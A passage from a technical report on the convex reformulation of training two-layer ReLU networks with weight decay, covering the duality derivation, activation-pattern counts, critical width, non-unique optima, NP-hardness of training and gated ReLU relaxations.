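minimise ½‖Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ| over all αⱼ and all uⱼ with ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1.

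Allowing lengths below 1 makes no difference, because a shorter uⱼ needs a larger αⱼ to produce the same output, which increases the penalty. If the uⱼ were fixed, the problem would be a lasso in the output weights.

### A lower bound for every network

Let r be any vector with one entry per training point, and let e = Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) − y be the network's error. Since ½‖e + r‖² cannot be negative, ½‖e‖² is at least −r·e − ½‖r‖². The loss is therefore at least

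r·y − ½‖r‖² + Σⱼ (β|αⱼ| − αⱼ r·max(0, Xuⱼ)).

Now suppose that |r·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every vector u of length at most 1. Then no term in the sum is negative, and the loss is at least r·y − ½‖r‖², whatever the weights and the width. The dual problem asks for the best bound of this kind:

maximise r·y − ½‖r‖² subject to |r·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

When the bound is tight, r is the vector of residuals, the targets minus the network's outputs. The constraint then means that no hidden unit matches the residuals well enough for the reduction in loss to outweigh its penalty, which is the stopping test in the algorithm of Bengio and colleagues. For a network trained by another method, one can shrink its residuals until they satisfy the constraint, then use the bound to calculate how far the network could be from the optimum.

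The dual problem has only n variables, but it has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible hidden unit.

### Splitting the constraints by activation pattern

To check the constraints for a given r, one has to maximise r·max(0, Xu) over all u of length at most 1. This is the NP-hard step in Bach's algorithm. Let D₁, …, D_P be all the activation patterns that a single unit can have on the training points. For vectors with the pattern Dᵢ, max(0, Xu) equals DᵢXu, so the task is

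maximise r·DᵢXu subject to ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0.

This is a linear objective over a convex set. The cones of the P patterns together cover the whole space, so the infinitely many constraints hold exactly when these P maxima, and the P maxima for −r, are all at most β. The problem is still hard because P can be enormous.

Each of the 2P constraints still contains a maximisation over u, which we can also remove by duality. We attach a multiplier to each of the n cone inequalities and write the multipliers as a vector λ ≥ 0. The maximum over u equals the minimum of ‖Xᵀ(Dᵢr + (2Dᵢ − I)λ)‖ over λ ≥ 0, so it is at most β exactly when some λ ≥ 0 makes this norm at most β. The dual problem now has finitely many variables and constraints.

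### The programme and its solution

The last step is to take the dual of this finite problem. Each length constraint contributes a multiplier and a direction, and their product is a vector: vᵢ for the constraint on r with pattern Dᵢ, and wᵢ for the constraint on −r. Maximising over λ forces vᵢ and wᵢ into the cone of Dᵢ, since otherwise λ could grow without limit. Maximising over r brings back the squared error. Pilanci and Ergen arrive at

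minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

The patterns Dᵢ depend only on the data, so they are constants in the programme. The squared error and the norms are convex in vᵢ and wᵢ, and the constraints are linear, so the programme is convex. It is a group lasso with cone constraints, where vᵢ represents the units with pattern Dᵢ and a positive output weight, and wᵢ represents those with a negative one. The same construction works for any convex loss.

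An optimal solution gives one hidden unit for each non-zero block:

- for vᵢ ≠ 0, u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖
- for wᵢ ≠ 0, u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and α = −√‖wᵢ‖

The cone constraint guarantees that a unit made from vᵢ has the pattern Dᵢ, so the unit outputs DᵢXvᵢ on the training points. Its weight decay penalty is (β/2)(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) = β‖vᵢ‖, as in the programme.

The new variables also remove both sources of non-convexity. In the one-point example of the first section, the weights (u, α) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) gave zero loss, but their midpoint did not. Both pairs now correspond to the same point, v = αu = 1. The switching disappears because each vᵢ must stay in the cone of its pattern.

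### A shorter proof, without duality

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, and Mishkin and colleagues proved the equivalence without duality. They translate solutions between the network and the convex programme in both directions and check that the loss never increases.

Any network can be turned into a feasible point of the programme with no higher loss. For each activation pattern Dᵢ, let vᵢ be the sum of |αⱼ|uⱼ over the units with that pattern and positive αⱼ, and let wᵢ be the same sum over those with negative αⱼ. The constraints hold because a convex cone contains all sums of its members. The outputs on the training points stay the same because units with the same pattern apply the same linear map there. The penalty cannot rise because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Conversely,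 the weight formula turns any feasible point of the programme into a network with the same loss. The two optima are therefore equal, provided the network has enough units for all the non-zero blocks of an optimal solution.

In this proof, units with the same pattern and output sign can be merged, so the programme needs only the patterns of a single unit, a point that Ergen and Pilanci emphasise. A brute-force search over the original problem would instead have to go through every combination of patterns across the m units.

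### The critical width

The critical width m* is the smallest number of non-zero blocks that an optimal solution of the programme can have. The network problem and the programme have the same optimal value when m ≥ m*. Finding m* requires solving the programme, but an upper bound is available in advance.

If we scale all the uⱼ to length 1 again and divide the network's outputs on the training points by the sum of the |αⱼ|, we get a weighted average of the vectors ±max(0, Xuⱼ) in n-dimensional space. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. So n + 1 units can produce the same outputs with the same penalty, and m* ≤ n + 1.

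*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) reduces this to n with an argument that is also a pruning algorithm. Let aⱼ = αⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) be the contribution of unit j to the outputs on the training set. If an optimal network has more than n active units, these vectors are linearly dependent, so Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ = 0 for some numbers cⱼ that are not all zero. Multiplying the contribution of each unit by 1 − tcⱼ therefore leaves the outputs unchanged, and the penalty is linear in t as long as all the factors stay non-negative. Since the network is optimal at t = 0, the penalty cannot fall in either direction, so it must be constant. Moving t until one factor reaches zero removes a unit, and the network is still optimal. Repeating this leaves units with linearly independent contributions, of which there can be at most n.

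For networks narrower than m*, the programme gives only a lower bound on the loss. The bound is strict, because a narrower network with the same loss would give an optimal solution with fewer than m* blocks. Mishkin and Pilanci also construct data for which the outputs of the best narrow network jump when β changes continuously.

Gradient descent can miss the optimum even when the width exceeds m*. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five points on a line using networks with 8, 15 and 50 hidden units, running stochastic gradient descent ten times for each width. All three widths exceed n + 1 = 6, so the theorem applies. Yet runs with 8 units got stuck above the optimum, and the number of successful runs rose only gradually with the width.

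### An example with three points

Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, and append a constant feature, so that a hidden unit with weights (a, b) computes max(0, ax + b). A straight line changes sign at most once, so the patterns 1 0 1 and 0 1 0 are impossible. The other six all occur:

| Pattern at −1, 0, 1 | Weights (a, b) | Example | f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) for this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
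| 1 1 1 | −b ≤ a ≤ b | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 ≤ b ≤ −a | (−2, 1) | −a − b |
| 0 1 1 | 0 ≤ b ≤ a | (2, 1) | a − b |
| 1 0 0 | a ≤ b ≤ 0 | (−2, −1) | b − a |
| 0 0 1 | −a ≤ b ≤ 0 | (2, −1) | a + b |
| 0 0 0 | b ≤ a ≤ −b | (0, −1) | 0 |

As the weight decay goes to zero, the network has to fit the data exactly, and the penalty selects an exact fit with the smallest total norm, Σⱼ |αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. An obvious candidate is |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). It has two units with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with output weight 1, so its total norm is 2.

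A suitable dual vector proves that no network does better. After dividing r by β, the dual problem in this limit is to maximise r·y subject to |r·max(0, Xu)| ≤ 1 for all u of length at most 1. The vector r = (1, −2, 1) gives r·y = 1 + 1 = 2. The last column of the table lists r·max(0, Xu) for each pattern. In every row, the inequalities on a and b put this number between 0 and |a|, and |a| is at most 1 because the vector (a, b) has length at most 1. So r is feasible, and every exact fit has a total norm of at least 2.

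The certificate corresponds to the number f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1), which measures how much the function bends between −1 and 1. This number must be 2 to fit the data, and a unit of norm 1 can contribute at most 1.

The certificate also shows that |x| is the only optimal function. To reach a total norm of 2, every unit must contribute as much bending as its norm allows, and the table shows that only positive multiples of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) do. The critical width in this limit is therefore 2, below the bound of n + 1 = 4.

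Other exact fits have larger norms. The function max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, −2x − 1), which is flat between −½ and ½, has a total norm of 2√5 ≈ 4.47. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) gives a general formula for the smallest norm when inputs are one-dimensional and the network may also add an unpenalised linear function and constant. This norm is the sum, over all the function's kinks, of the change in slope times √(1 + t²), where t is the position of the kink. The formula gives 2 · 1 = 2 for |x| and 2 · 2 · √1.25 ≈ 4.47 for the flat-bottomed function, so the unpenalised terms do not reduce the norm of either function. The factor √(1 + t²) comes from penalising the constants b along with the slopes, and it makes kinks far from zero add more to the norm.

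The example can also be solved for positive β:

- For 0 < β < ½, the optimum is β + (1 − 2β)|x|. It needs a third unit, the constant (0, 1).
- For ½ ≤ β < 2, only the constant unit is left, and the optimum is (2 − β)/3 everywhere.
- For β ≥ 2, the optimum is the zero function.

With β = 0.1, for instance, the non-zero blocks are (0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0) and (0, 0.1). The weight formula turns them into units with input weights of about (0.89, 0), (−0.89, 0) and (0, 0.32) and output weights of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.32. The outputs on the training points are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so the squared-error term is 0.015, the penalty is 0.1 · 1.7 = 0.17, and the loss is 0.185. The residuals r = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) satisfy the dual constraints and give the bound 0.2 − 0.015 = 0.185, which equals the loss.

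The critical width depends on both β and the data, and it can rise as the penalty grows. Here it is 2 in the limit β → 0, then rises to 3 before falling to 1 and finally to 0.

### A sparse mixture of linear models

Each vᵢ and wᵢ is a linear model, and Dᵢ determines which training points it applies to. The prediction at a training point is the sum of the vᵢ models that apply there minus the sum of the wᵢ models that apply there. Pilanci and Ergen therefore describe ReLU networks as "sparse mixtures of linear models". In the example with β = 0.1, the model 0.8x applies to the right-hand point, −0.8x to the left-hand point, and the constant 0.1 to all three.

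The group penalty makes the mixture sparse. The programme has 2P candidate models, and some optimal solution uses at most n of them. Training with weight decay is therefore a form of feature selection, in which the candidate features are copies of the data with some rows set to zero.

The patterns act as fixed gates, but the cone constraints require each model's output vᵢ·x to be non-negative at the training points where its gate is on and non-positive at the others. Without these constraints, the programme would describe a network of gated ReLUs.

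The programme defines the gates only at the training points. At a new input x, the sign of vᵢ·x determines whether a unit in the ReLU network is on or off. Two solutions that match on all the training data can therefore differ elsewhere.

### The set of all optimal networks

Pilanci and Ergen's theorem gives one optimal network. Wang and colleagues proved that for m ≥ m* the programme yields every optimal network, up to the order of the units and splitting. Splitting replaces a unit (u, α) with several scaled copies (√γᵢu, √γᵢα), where the γᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. This changes neither the function nor the penalty. In one of their examples, with three training points in the plane, the programme has a single non-zero block, (0.86, −0.79). A network with five hidden units that they trained by gradient descent ended up with split copies of this unit.

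Besides the harmless ambiguity of splitting, the programme can have more than one optimal solution. Mishkin and Pilanci describe the full set of solutions for strictly convex losses, such as the squared error, and β > 0. Two averaging arguments give most of the description. If two solutions had different outputs on the training points, their average would have a strictly smaller error and no larger penalty, which is impossible, so all solutions have the same outputs ŷ. If the block vᵢ pointed in different directions in two solutions, the average would have a strictly smaller penalty, so each block has a fixed direction. Only the lengths of the blocks can vary. They must be non-negative and satisfy the linear equations for reproducing ŷ, so the solutions form a polytope. Its corners correspond to the networks whose units make linearly independent contributions, which are the networks that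 the pruning algorithm produces. The square roots in the weight formula map the polytope to a curved surface in the space of network weights.

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, add that the optimal dual vector determines the directions, as (1, −2, 1) did above. They give a small example with more than one optimal function. There are two data points, at x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1, a constant feature and β = 0.1. One optimum is the constant function 0.95, which needs a single unit. Another uses two units, each active at only one of the points:

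0.95 · [max(0, (1 + √3x)/4) + max(0, (1 − √3x)/4)].

It also equals 0.95 at both points and has the same total norm, 0.95. Between the points it drops to 0.475, and at x = 10 it is about 4.35, while the constant function is still 0.95. Every weighted average of the two functions is also optimal. All optimal networks have the same sum of squared weights, so weight decay cannot be used to choose between these functions.

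For exact fits of one-dimensional data, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the function of smallest norm is unique if the penalty includes the constants b and the network has the free linear term. With this term, the constant function in the example would have zero penalty, and the tie would disappear. Kim and colleagues construct data sets showing that uniqueness can fail for networks without the free term, for networks without the constants, and for two-dimensional inputs. They conjecture, however, that the data sets that produce such ties are rare, in the sense of having measure zero.

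The width m determines whether the optimal networks are connected in weight space. At m = m* there are finitely many, so each is isolated. One more unit makes splitting possible, which creates continuous families of optimal networks. Kim and colleagues prove that the whole set is connected once the width reaches min(n + 1, m* + M*), where M* is the largest number of units with linearly independent contributions that an optimal network can have. In the two-point example, m* = 1 and M* = 2. With two hidden units, no path of optimal networks connects the constant function to the other solution, but with three, a path can gradually scale one function down while scaling the other up.

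### Stationary points and downhill paths

Wang and colleagues show that every stationary point of the training loss, where gradient descent can stop, is a global optimum of a smaller convex programme that contains only the patterns of the network's own units. These patterns must also record which training points lie exactly on a unit's boundary. A network at a stationary point therefore already has the best weights for its patterns, and it can improve only if it gains new patterns.

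Wang and colleagues proved that if the width m is at least n + 1 + m*, a continuous path on which the loss never rises leads from any network to a global optimum. Kim and colleagues lowered the required width to n + 1 and showed that such a path can reach any global optimum.

Gradient descent need not follow such a path. In the one-point example of the first section, a unit with a negative input weight got stuck, and the same can happen with weight decay and n + 1 = 2 hidden units. If both units start with negative input weights, gradient descent shrinks all the weights towards zero, where the loss is ½. For β < 1 the optimal loss is lower, at β − β²/2. Raising one unit's input and output weights together would lead from the zero network to the optimum, but the gradient at the zero network is zero, so gradient descent stays there.

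### Optimal training and test error

The equivalence concerns the training objective, so an optimal network can still predict badly on new data. On each of ten small classification data sets, Mishkin and Pilanci trained a network to optimality and then searched the set of optima for others. These networks had the same training objective value, but the best and worst differed in test accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points, depending on the data set, and by at least 20 points on four of the ten. On a horse colic data set, accuracies ranged from 59% to 85%.

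Most of the best networks were found by minimising the test error directly, which nobody can do in practice, so these figures measure the spread among the optima rather than an achievable gain. Choosing among the optima by validation error never gave a better result than the solution with the smallest norm in the convex programme, and gave a worse one on eight of the ten data sets. If exact ties are as rare as Kim and colleagues conjecture, these data sets are either exceptional or have many solutions that are optimal only to within numerical precision, but choosing a network is equally difficult in both cases.

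The objective can also be a poor one, because the zero network can be optimal. The lower bound shows that this happens exactly when r = y satisfies the dual constraints, which means that |y·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for all u of length at most 1. In the three-point example this happens at β = 2. Many analyses of wide networks divide the output by a factor s that grows with the width. The units then need larger weights to produce the same output, which replaces β by sβ in the programme. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, use this kind of scaling to show that if β does not shrink fast enough as the width grows, the zero network is the only global optimum at all sufficiently large widths.

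They then trained such networks on a small data set on yacht resistance. With stochastic gradient descent, the weights collapsed to zero, as the theory predicts. With Adam and the same penalty in the loss, the weights stayed away from zero even after a million passes through the data. Adam was therefore worse at minimising the stated objective, although a network that outputs zero for every input is useless.

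## How the programme grows, and the hardness results behind it

The exact programme has two blocks of variables for every activation pattern the data allow, so its size depends on the number of such patterns.

### Counting activation patterns

Each training point xᵢ defines a hyperplane through the origin that separates the weight vectors u for which u·xᵢ is positive from those for which it is negative. Two weight vectors have the same pattern when none of the n hyperplanes separates them, so P is the number of regions into which the hyperplanes divide the space of weight vectors.

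We can count the regions by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through, and it passes through as many regions as there are pieces into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it. It also has one dimension less than the whole space. Let r be the rank of the data, the number of linearly independent directions among the training points. The largest possible count then satisfies

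P(n, r) = P(n − 1, r) + P(n − 1, r − 1),

and it equals 2 when there is only one point or one dimension. This gives the bound that Pilanci and Ergen use:

P ≤ 2 · [(n − 1 choose 0) + (n − 1 choose 1) + … + (n − 1 choose r − 1)]

For n = 3 and r = 2, the bound equals 2 · (1 + 2) = 6, the number of patterns in the previous section's three-point example. Points in general position reach the bound, but those in the first section's example fall short because two of them define the same hyperplane.

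The programme has 2dP variables and 2nP linear inequalities. For 300 points in general position, with as many inputs as the rank, the numbers are:

| Rank r | Patterns | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 2,400 | 360,000 |
| 3 | 89,702 | 538,212 | 5.4 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 4.3 × 10³¹ | 6.4 × 10³² |
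| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁹³ | 1.2 × 10⁹³ |

At rank 10, storing the variables alone would take about 15 exabytes. At rank 300, the points are linearly independent, so all 2³⁰⁰ lists of 0s and 1s occur.

### The cost of solving the programme

Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for convex programmes of this kind, solve a system of linear equations in all the variables at each step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. Pilanci and Ergen give the total running time as order d³r³(n/r)^(3r), leaving out a factor that depends only on r. For a fixed rank r, this is polynomial in n with degree 3r. Doubling the number of training points multiplies the bound by 512 at rank 3 and by about a billion at rank 10.

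The bound does not depend on the width m. The older exact method by Arora and colleagues, which searches over all combinations of patterns, takes time of order 2ᵐn^(dm). With three inputs and 50 hidden units, the exponent of n is 150 for that method and 9 for the convex programme.

The rank is small when the data have few features, and also in convolutional networks, where each hidden unit takes a small patch of an image as input. A 3 × 3 filter on a single-channel image has nine weights, so the rank is at most 9 however large the image is. But in Pilanci and Ergen's simplest convolutional model, every patch counts as a data point. Three hundred images of 28 × 28 pixels contain 202,800 patches, for which the bound on P is about 10³⁸. So even when low rank makes the solving time polynomial, the full programme can still be too large to solve. Practical solvers use only a sample of the patterns,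 as described in a later section.

### Training with a prescribed number of units

Several theorems show that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard. The ones in this part all fix the number of hidden units and omit weight decay.

Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, considered two hidden units whose weighted sum passes through a third ReLU. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network can fit targets of 0 and 1 exactly, if the number of inputs can grow. The proof starts from an NP-complete problem in geometry: find two hyperplanes such that all points of one class lie in one of the quadrants they form and all other points lie outside it. The network

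max(0, 1 − max(0, a₁(x)) − max(0, a₂(x))),

with affine functions a₁ and a₂, equals 1 in the quadrant where both functions are at most 0, and drops to 0 further away. It can therefore express such a separation. For a fixed number of inputs, Boob and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm.

*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose output is a plain weighted sum, as in the rest of this report, and whose units have no constant terms. Even for a single ReLU, finding the weights with the smallest squared error is NP-hard, and so is getting within a large factor of that error. If one ReLU can fit the data exactly, its weights u are easy to find by solving a linear programme with the constraints u·x = y where y is positive and u·x ≤ 0 where y is zero. For any fixed number of units from two upwards, finding an exact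 fit is NP-hard even when one is known to exist. Here too, the hardness results require that the number of inputs can grow.

Training is also hard with only two inputs if the number of units can grow instead. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether m units can fit n points in the plane exactly, where m is part of the problem and smaller than n. They build the target function from "levees", straight strips on which the function rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0, each using four ReLUs. The data points restrict each levee to a few possible slopes, and the choice of slopes encodes a solution to a logic puzzle. Because it is already hard to decide whether zero error is possible, it is also hard to approximate the minimum error within any factor. The exception, which is related to input-convex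 networks, is when the fitted function must be convex. An exact fit then takes time exponential in m²d but only polynomial in the size of the data.

With two outputs, the problem becomes harder still. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved that fitting data exactly with two inputs, two outputs and a prescribed number of ReLUs is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most researchers believe is harder than any problem in NP. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had shown this for networks with specially designed connections and conjectured it for fully connected ones. With one output, we can merge each unit's output weight into its input weights,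 up to a sign, and the problem is convex once the patterns and signs are known. With two outputs, the unit's two output weights share the same input weights, so some products of weights remain. As a result, some data sets with whole-number entries can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

If the number of inputs and the number of neurons are both constant, the search by Arora and colleagues runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) extended this result to deeper networks in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. It is not known whether other networks of constant size can be trained in polynomial time. However, Brand and colleagues show how to replace any such network with a larger one of the same depth that can represent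 at least the same functions and can be trained in polynomial time.

### Why the exact programme does not contradict these results

Extra units also make exact fitting easy for two-layer networks. A network with n hidden units can fit n points exactly without any search, provided no input occurs with two different targets. Projecting the points onto a random direction gives distinct inputs different positions, and the network can then connect the targets with straight segments in that order. All the hard instances for exact fitting therefore have fewer units than data points.

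Froese and Hertrich point out that their hardness result is compatible with the exact programme, because the programme needs at least m* units, which can be as many as n, and minimises a loss with weight decay. For points in the plane with a constant feature, the rank is 3 and there are at most n² − n + 2 patterns, so the programme has polynomial size. For the same points, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given smaller number of units is enough for an exact fit.

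Letting β go to zero does not help either, because the exact fit with the smallest total norm need not have the fewest units.

### Whether the exponential dependence is avoidable

Pilanci and Ergen, citing Boob and colleagues, remark that the exponential dependence on the dimension cannot be improved unless P = NP, even for two hidden units. The cited theorem does not support this claim for the programme, because it covers networks with two hidden units, a ReLU output and no weight decay, while the programme solves the training problem only for m ≥ m*. Boob and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for exact fitting with as many hidden units as data points.

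The claim is nevertheless correct, for a different reason. According to the previous section, the zero network is optimal for the squared error exactly when |y·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for all u of length at most 1. Suppose no target is negative. For a given u, y·max(0, Xu) is the sum of yᵢxᵢ·u over the points where the unit is active. This sum includes every positive term and no negative one, so no other subset of the points gives a larger sum. The largest value over all such u is therefore the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The zero network is optimal exactly when this length is at most β.

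In the three-point example, the vectors yᵢxᵢ are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The longest sum is (0, 2), with length 2, and the zero network is optimal for all β ≥ 2.

Finding the longest sum is known to be NP-hard when the dimension can grow, so deciding whether the zero network is optimal is NP-hard too. This holds at every width, because whenever the zero network is not optimal, a single unit can improve on it.

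*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty of finding the longest sum depends on the dimension d. The paper studies this problem because the longest sum also measures how strongly the output of an ICNN with one hidden layer can react to a change in its input. Existing exact methods take time of order n^(d−1), because they go through all the candidate sums, one for each activation pattern. The paper proves that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d for any method, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Several other groups proved similar results independently in 2026, one of them with a pipeline of AI agents.

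Any exact training method for the squared error must therefore have the dimension d in the exponent of n, as the convex programme does. A better method could at most reduce the constant multiplying d. However, some methods approximate the longest sum to within any fixed percentage of the optimum, and the power of n in their running time does not depend on d.

### MAX-CUT and approximate training

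Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, study how well the wide problem with weight decay can be approximated. They mainly consider classification with labels yᵢ = ±1, where the task is to find the network with the smallest weight penalty among those with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training point. The width is at least m*, so the dual problem has the same optimal value.

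If all labels are 1, the dual vector q (written r in the previous section) has no negative entries, and the dual constraint says that the sum of any subset of the vectors qᵢxᵢ has length at most 1. Checking this means deciding whether to include each point, and the squared length of the sum is a quadratic function of these yes-or-no choices. MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the largest total weight, has the same form.

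Using this link, Wang and Pilanci proved that it is NP-hard to find a network whose objective is within about 0.6% of the optimum. The result also covers the hinge loss and other losses that satisfy a scaling condition. The squared error does not satisfy it. The hard data sets in the proof contain only one class, unlike those in ordinary classification problems.

For some kinds of data there are guarantees:

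- If points of the same class never form an obtuse angle and points of different classes never form an acute one, the problem can be solved to any accuracy in polynomial time. Within a class, adding another vector never shortens a sum, so the longest sum contains all of them and no search is necessary. Two hidden units are enough, one for each class.
- If only the condition on different classes holds, the two classes can still be treated separately, but each leads to a problem like MAX-CUT. A polynomial-time randomised algorithm comes within about 25% of the optimum.
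- For general data, the objective is within a factor of √(π/2)/(1 − c) of the optimum. The number c, between 0 and 1, depends on how the longest sums of the two classes compare at the dual optimum, so the guarantee is not known in advance.

The 25% comes from a relaxation of MAX-CUT that replaces the products of the ±1 choices with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, a symmetric matrix M for which z·Mz is never negative. This overestimates the squared length of the longest sum by a factor of at most π/2, and hence the length by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. To get a network, the algorithm uses the matrix to draw random lists of signs, each of which gives an activation pattern of the data, and then trains with only these patterns. The number of patterns it needs grows like log n, apart from constants that depend on the data. The resulting network uses gated ReLUs, with the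 sampled patterns as gates.

The guarantee is weaker when the classes are mixed because checking even a single dual constraint is then intractable in high dimensions, even approximately. If q has entries of both signs, q·max(0, Xu) is itself a two-layer ReLU network, with u as its input and the training points as its hidden weight vectors. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether such a network ever has a positive output takes time n to a power proportional to d, again under the exponential time hypothesis. Approximating the network's maximum output within any factor would answer this question, so it is equally hard. This rules out the most direct way of extending Wang and Pilanci's method to mixed classes, though it does not prove that training on them is as hard to approximate.

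### A programme without activation patterns

Because the wide problem is NP-hard, any exact convex reformulation must be very large or hard to solve, unless P = NP. Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation is very large, while the one in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) is small but hard to solve.

Each hidden unit is described by a vector s that stacks four vectors: the unit's outputs a = max(0, Xu), the negative parts b = max(0, −Xu), the input weights u and the output weights v. With c outputs, s has 2n + d + c entries. The variable of the programme is the matrix S = Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ, which contains all products of two entries of s, summed over the units. The network's outputs on the training set are sums of products of a and v, and the weight decay penalty is a sum of squares, so both are linear in S. The definition of the ReLU becomes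 Xu = a − b and a·b = 0, with a and b non-negative. Both equations can also be written as linear constraints on S.

The remaining requirement is that S is a sum of terms ssᵀ in which a and b are non-negative. The part of S that belongs to a and b is then a "completely positive" matrix. The requirement is convex because the sum of two matrices that meet it also meets it. The reformulation is exact once the network has as many units as the number of terms such a sum can require, which grows at most quadratically with n.

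For 300 points with ten inputs and one output, the matrix S has 611 rows and 373,321 entries, whereas the exact programme has up to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ variables. But optimising over completely positive matrices, known as copositive programming, is NP-hard.

Prakhya and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They ask only that S is positive semidefinite and that its entries for a and b are non-negative. The result is a semidefinite programme, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time and whose optimum is a lower bound on the training loss. They compared this bound with the best of five runs of stochastic gradient descent with 300 hidden units, on random regression problems with 25 points and on a spiral-shaped classification problem with 60 points:

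| Data | Weight decay | Loss from gradient descent | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 8.09 | 7.28 | 90% |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Spiral | 0.1 | 16.59 | 16.24 | 98% |
| Spiral | 0.01 | 15.16 | 11.66 | 77% |

The true optimum lies between the two values, so the relaxation is at least as tight as the ratio suggests. Prakhya and colleagues caution that 300 units may be too few, since their bound on the critical width is quadratic in n. The Carathéodory argument of the previous section gives a smaller bound. With c outputs, each unit contributes a point in nc-dimensional space, so nc + 1 units are enough, which is 126 for the random problems and 181 for the spiral. Since 300 units are therefore enough, the gap must arise because gradient descent missed the optimum or because the relaxation is loose, and the experiment does not show which.

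Both test problems have only two inputs, so they have at most 50 and 120 activation patterns, respectively. It is therefore unknown how tight the relaxation is for data with so many patterns that one would want to avoid listing them. Running time is also a serious obstacle, since the spiral took 15 to 26 minutes and 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 features each, took up to 43 hours. A rounding heuristic then turned the digit solution into a network with 78% to 79% test accuracy, compared with 80% to 82% for gradient descent.

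## Fixed gates: from ReLU to gated ReLU

Without its cone constraints, the exact programme is an ordinary group lasso, which is much easier to solve. It then describes a network of gated ReLUs instead of ReLUs.

### Separating the gate from the linear part

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) introduced the gated ReLU in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* under the name GaLU, for gated linear unit. A ReLU unit uses the same vector for the gate g and the linear weights u, but they saw no strong theoretical reason for this.

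A small change in the gate vector g normally leaves every training point on the same side of the gate's hyperplane, so the derivative of the loss with respect to g is zero and gradient descent cannot train g. Fiat and colleagues therefore choose the gate vectors at random and train only the linear weights. If the loss is squared error without weight decay, training with k gates is a linear regression on k copies of the data, each copy having zeros in the rows where its gate is off.

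Fixed gates also remove the trap in the first section's one-point example, where a ReLU unit that started at u = −1 never moved. With a fixed gate that is on at the data point, the loss is ½(u − 1)², and gradient descent moves u from −1 to the optimum at 1.

### Weight decay and the group lasso

If each gated unit also has an output weight αᵢ, and weight decay applies to both layers, the training problem is to minimise

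½‖Σᵢ αᵢDᵢXuᵢ − y‖² + (β/2) Σᵢ (‖uᵢ‖² + αᵢ²),

where Dᵢ is the activation pattern of gate i. The outputs depend only on the products zᵢ = αᵢuᵢ, and balancing the two layers, as for ReLU units, reduces the penalty to β Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖. Mishkin and colleagues conclude that the problem is equivalent to

minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢXzᵢ − y‖² + β Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖,

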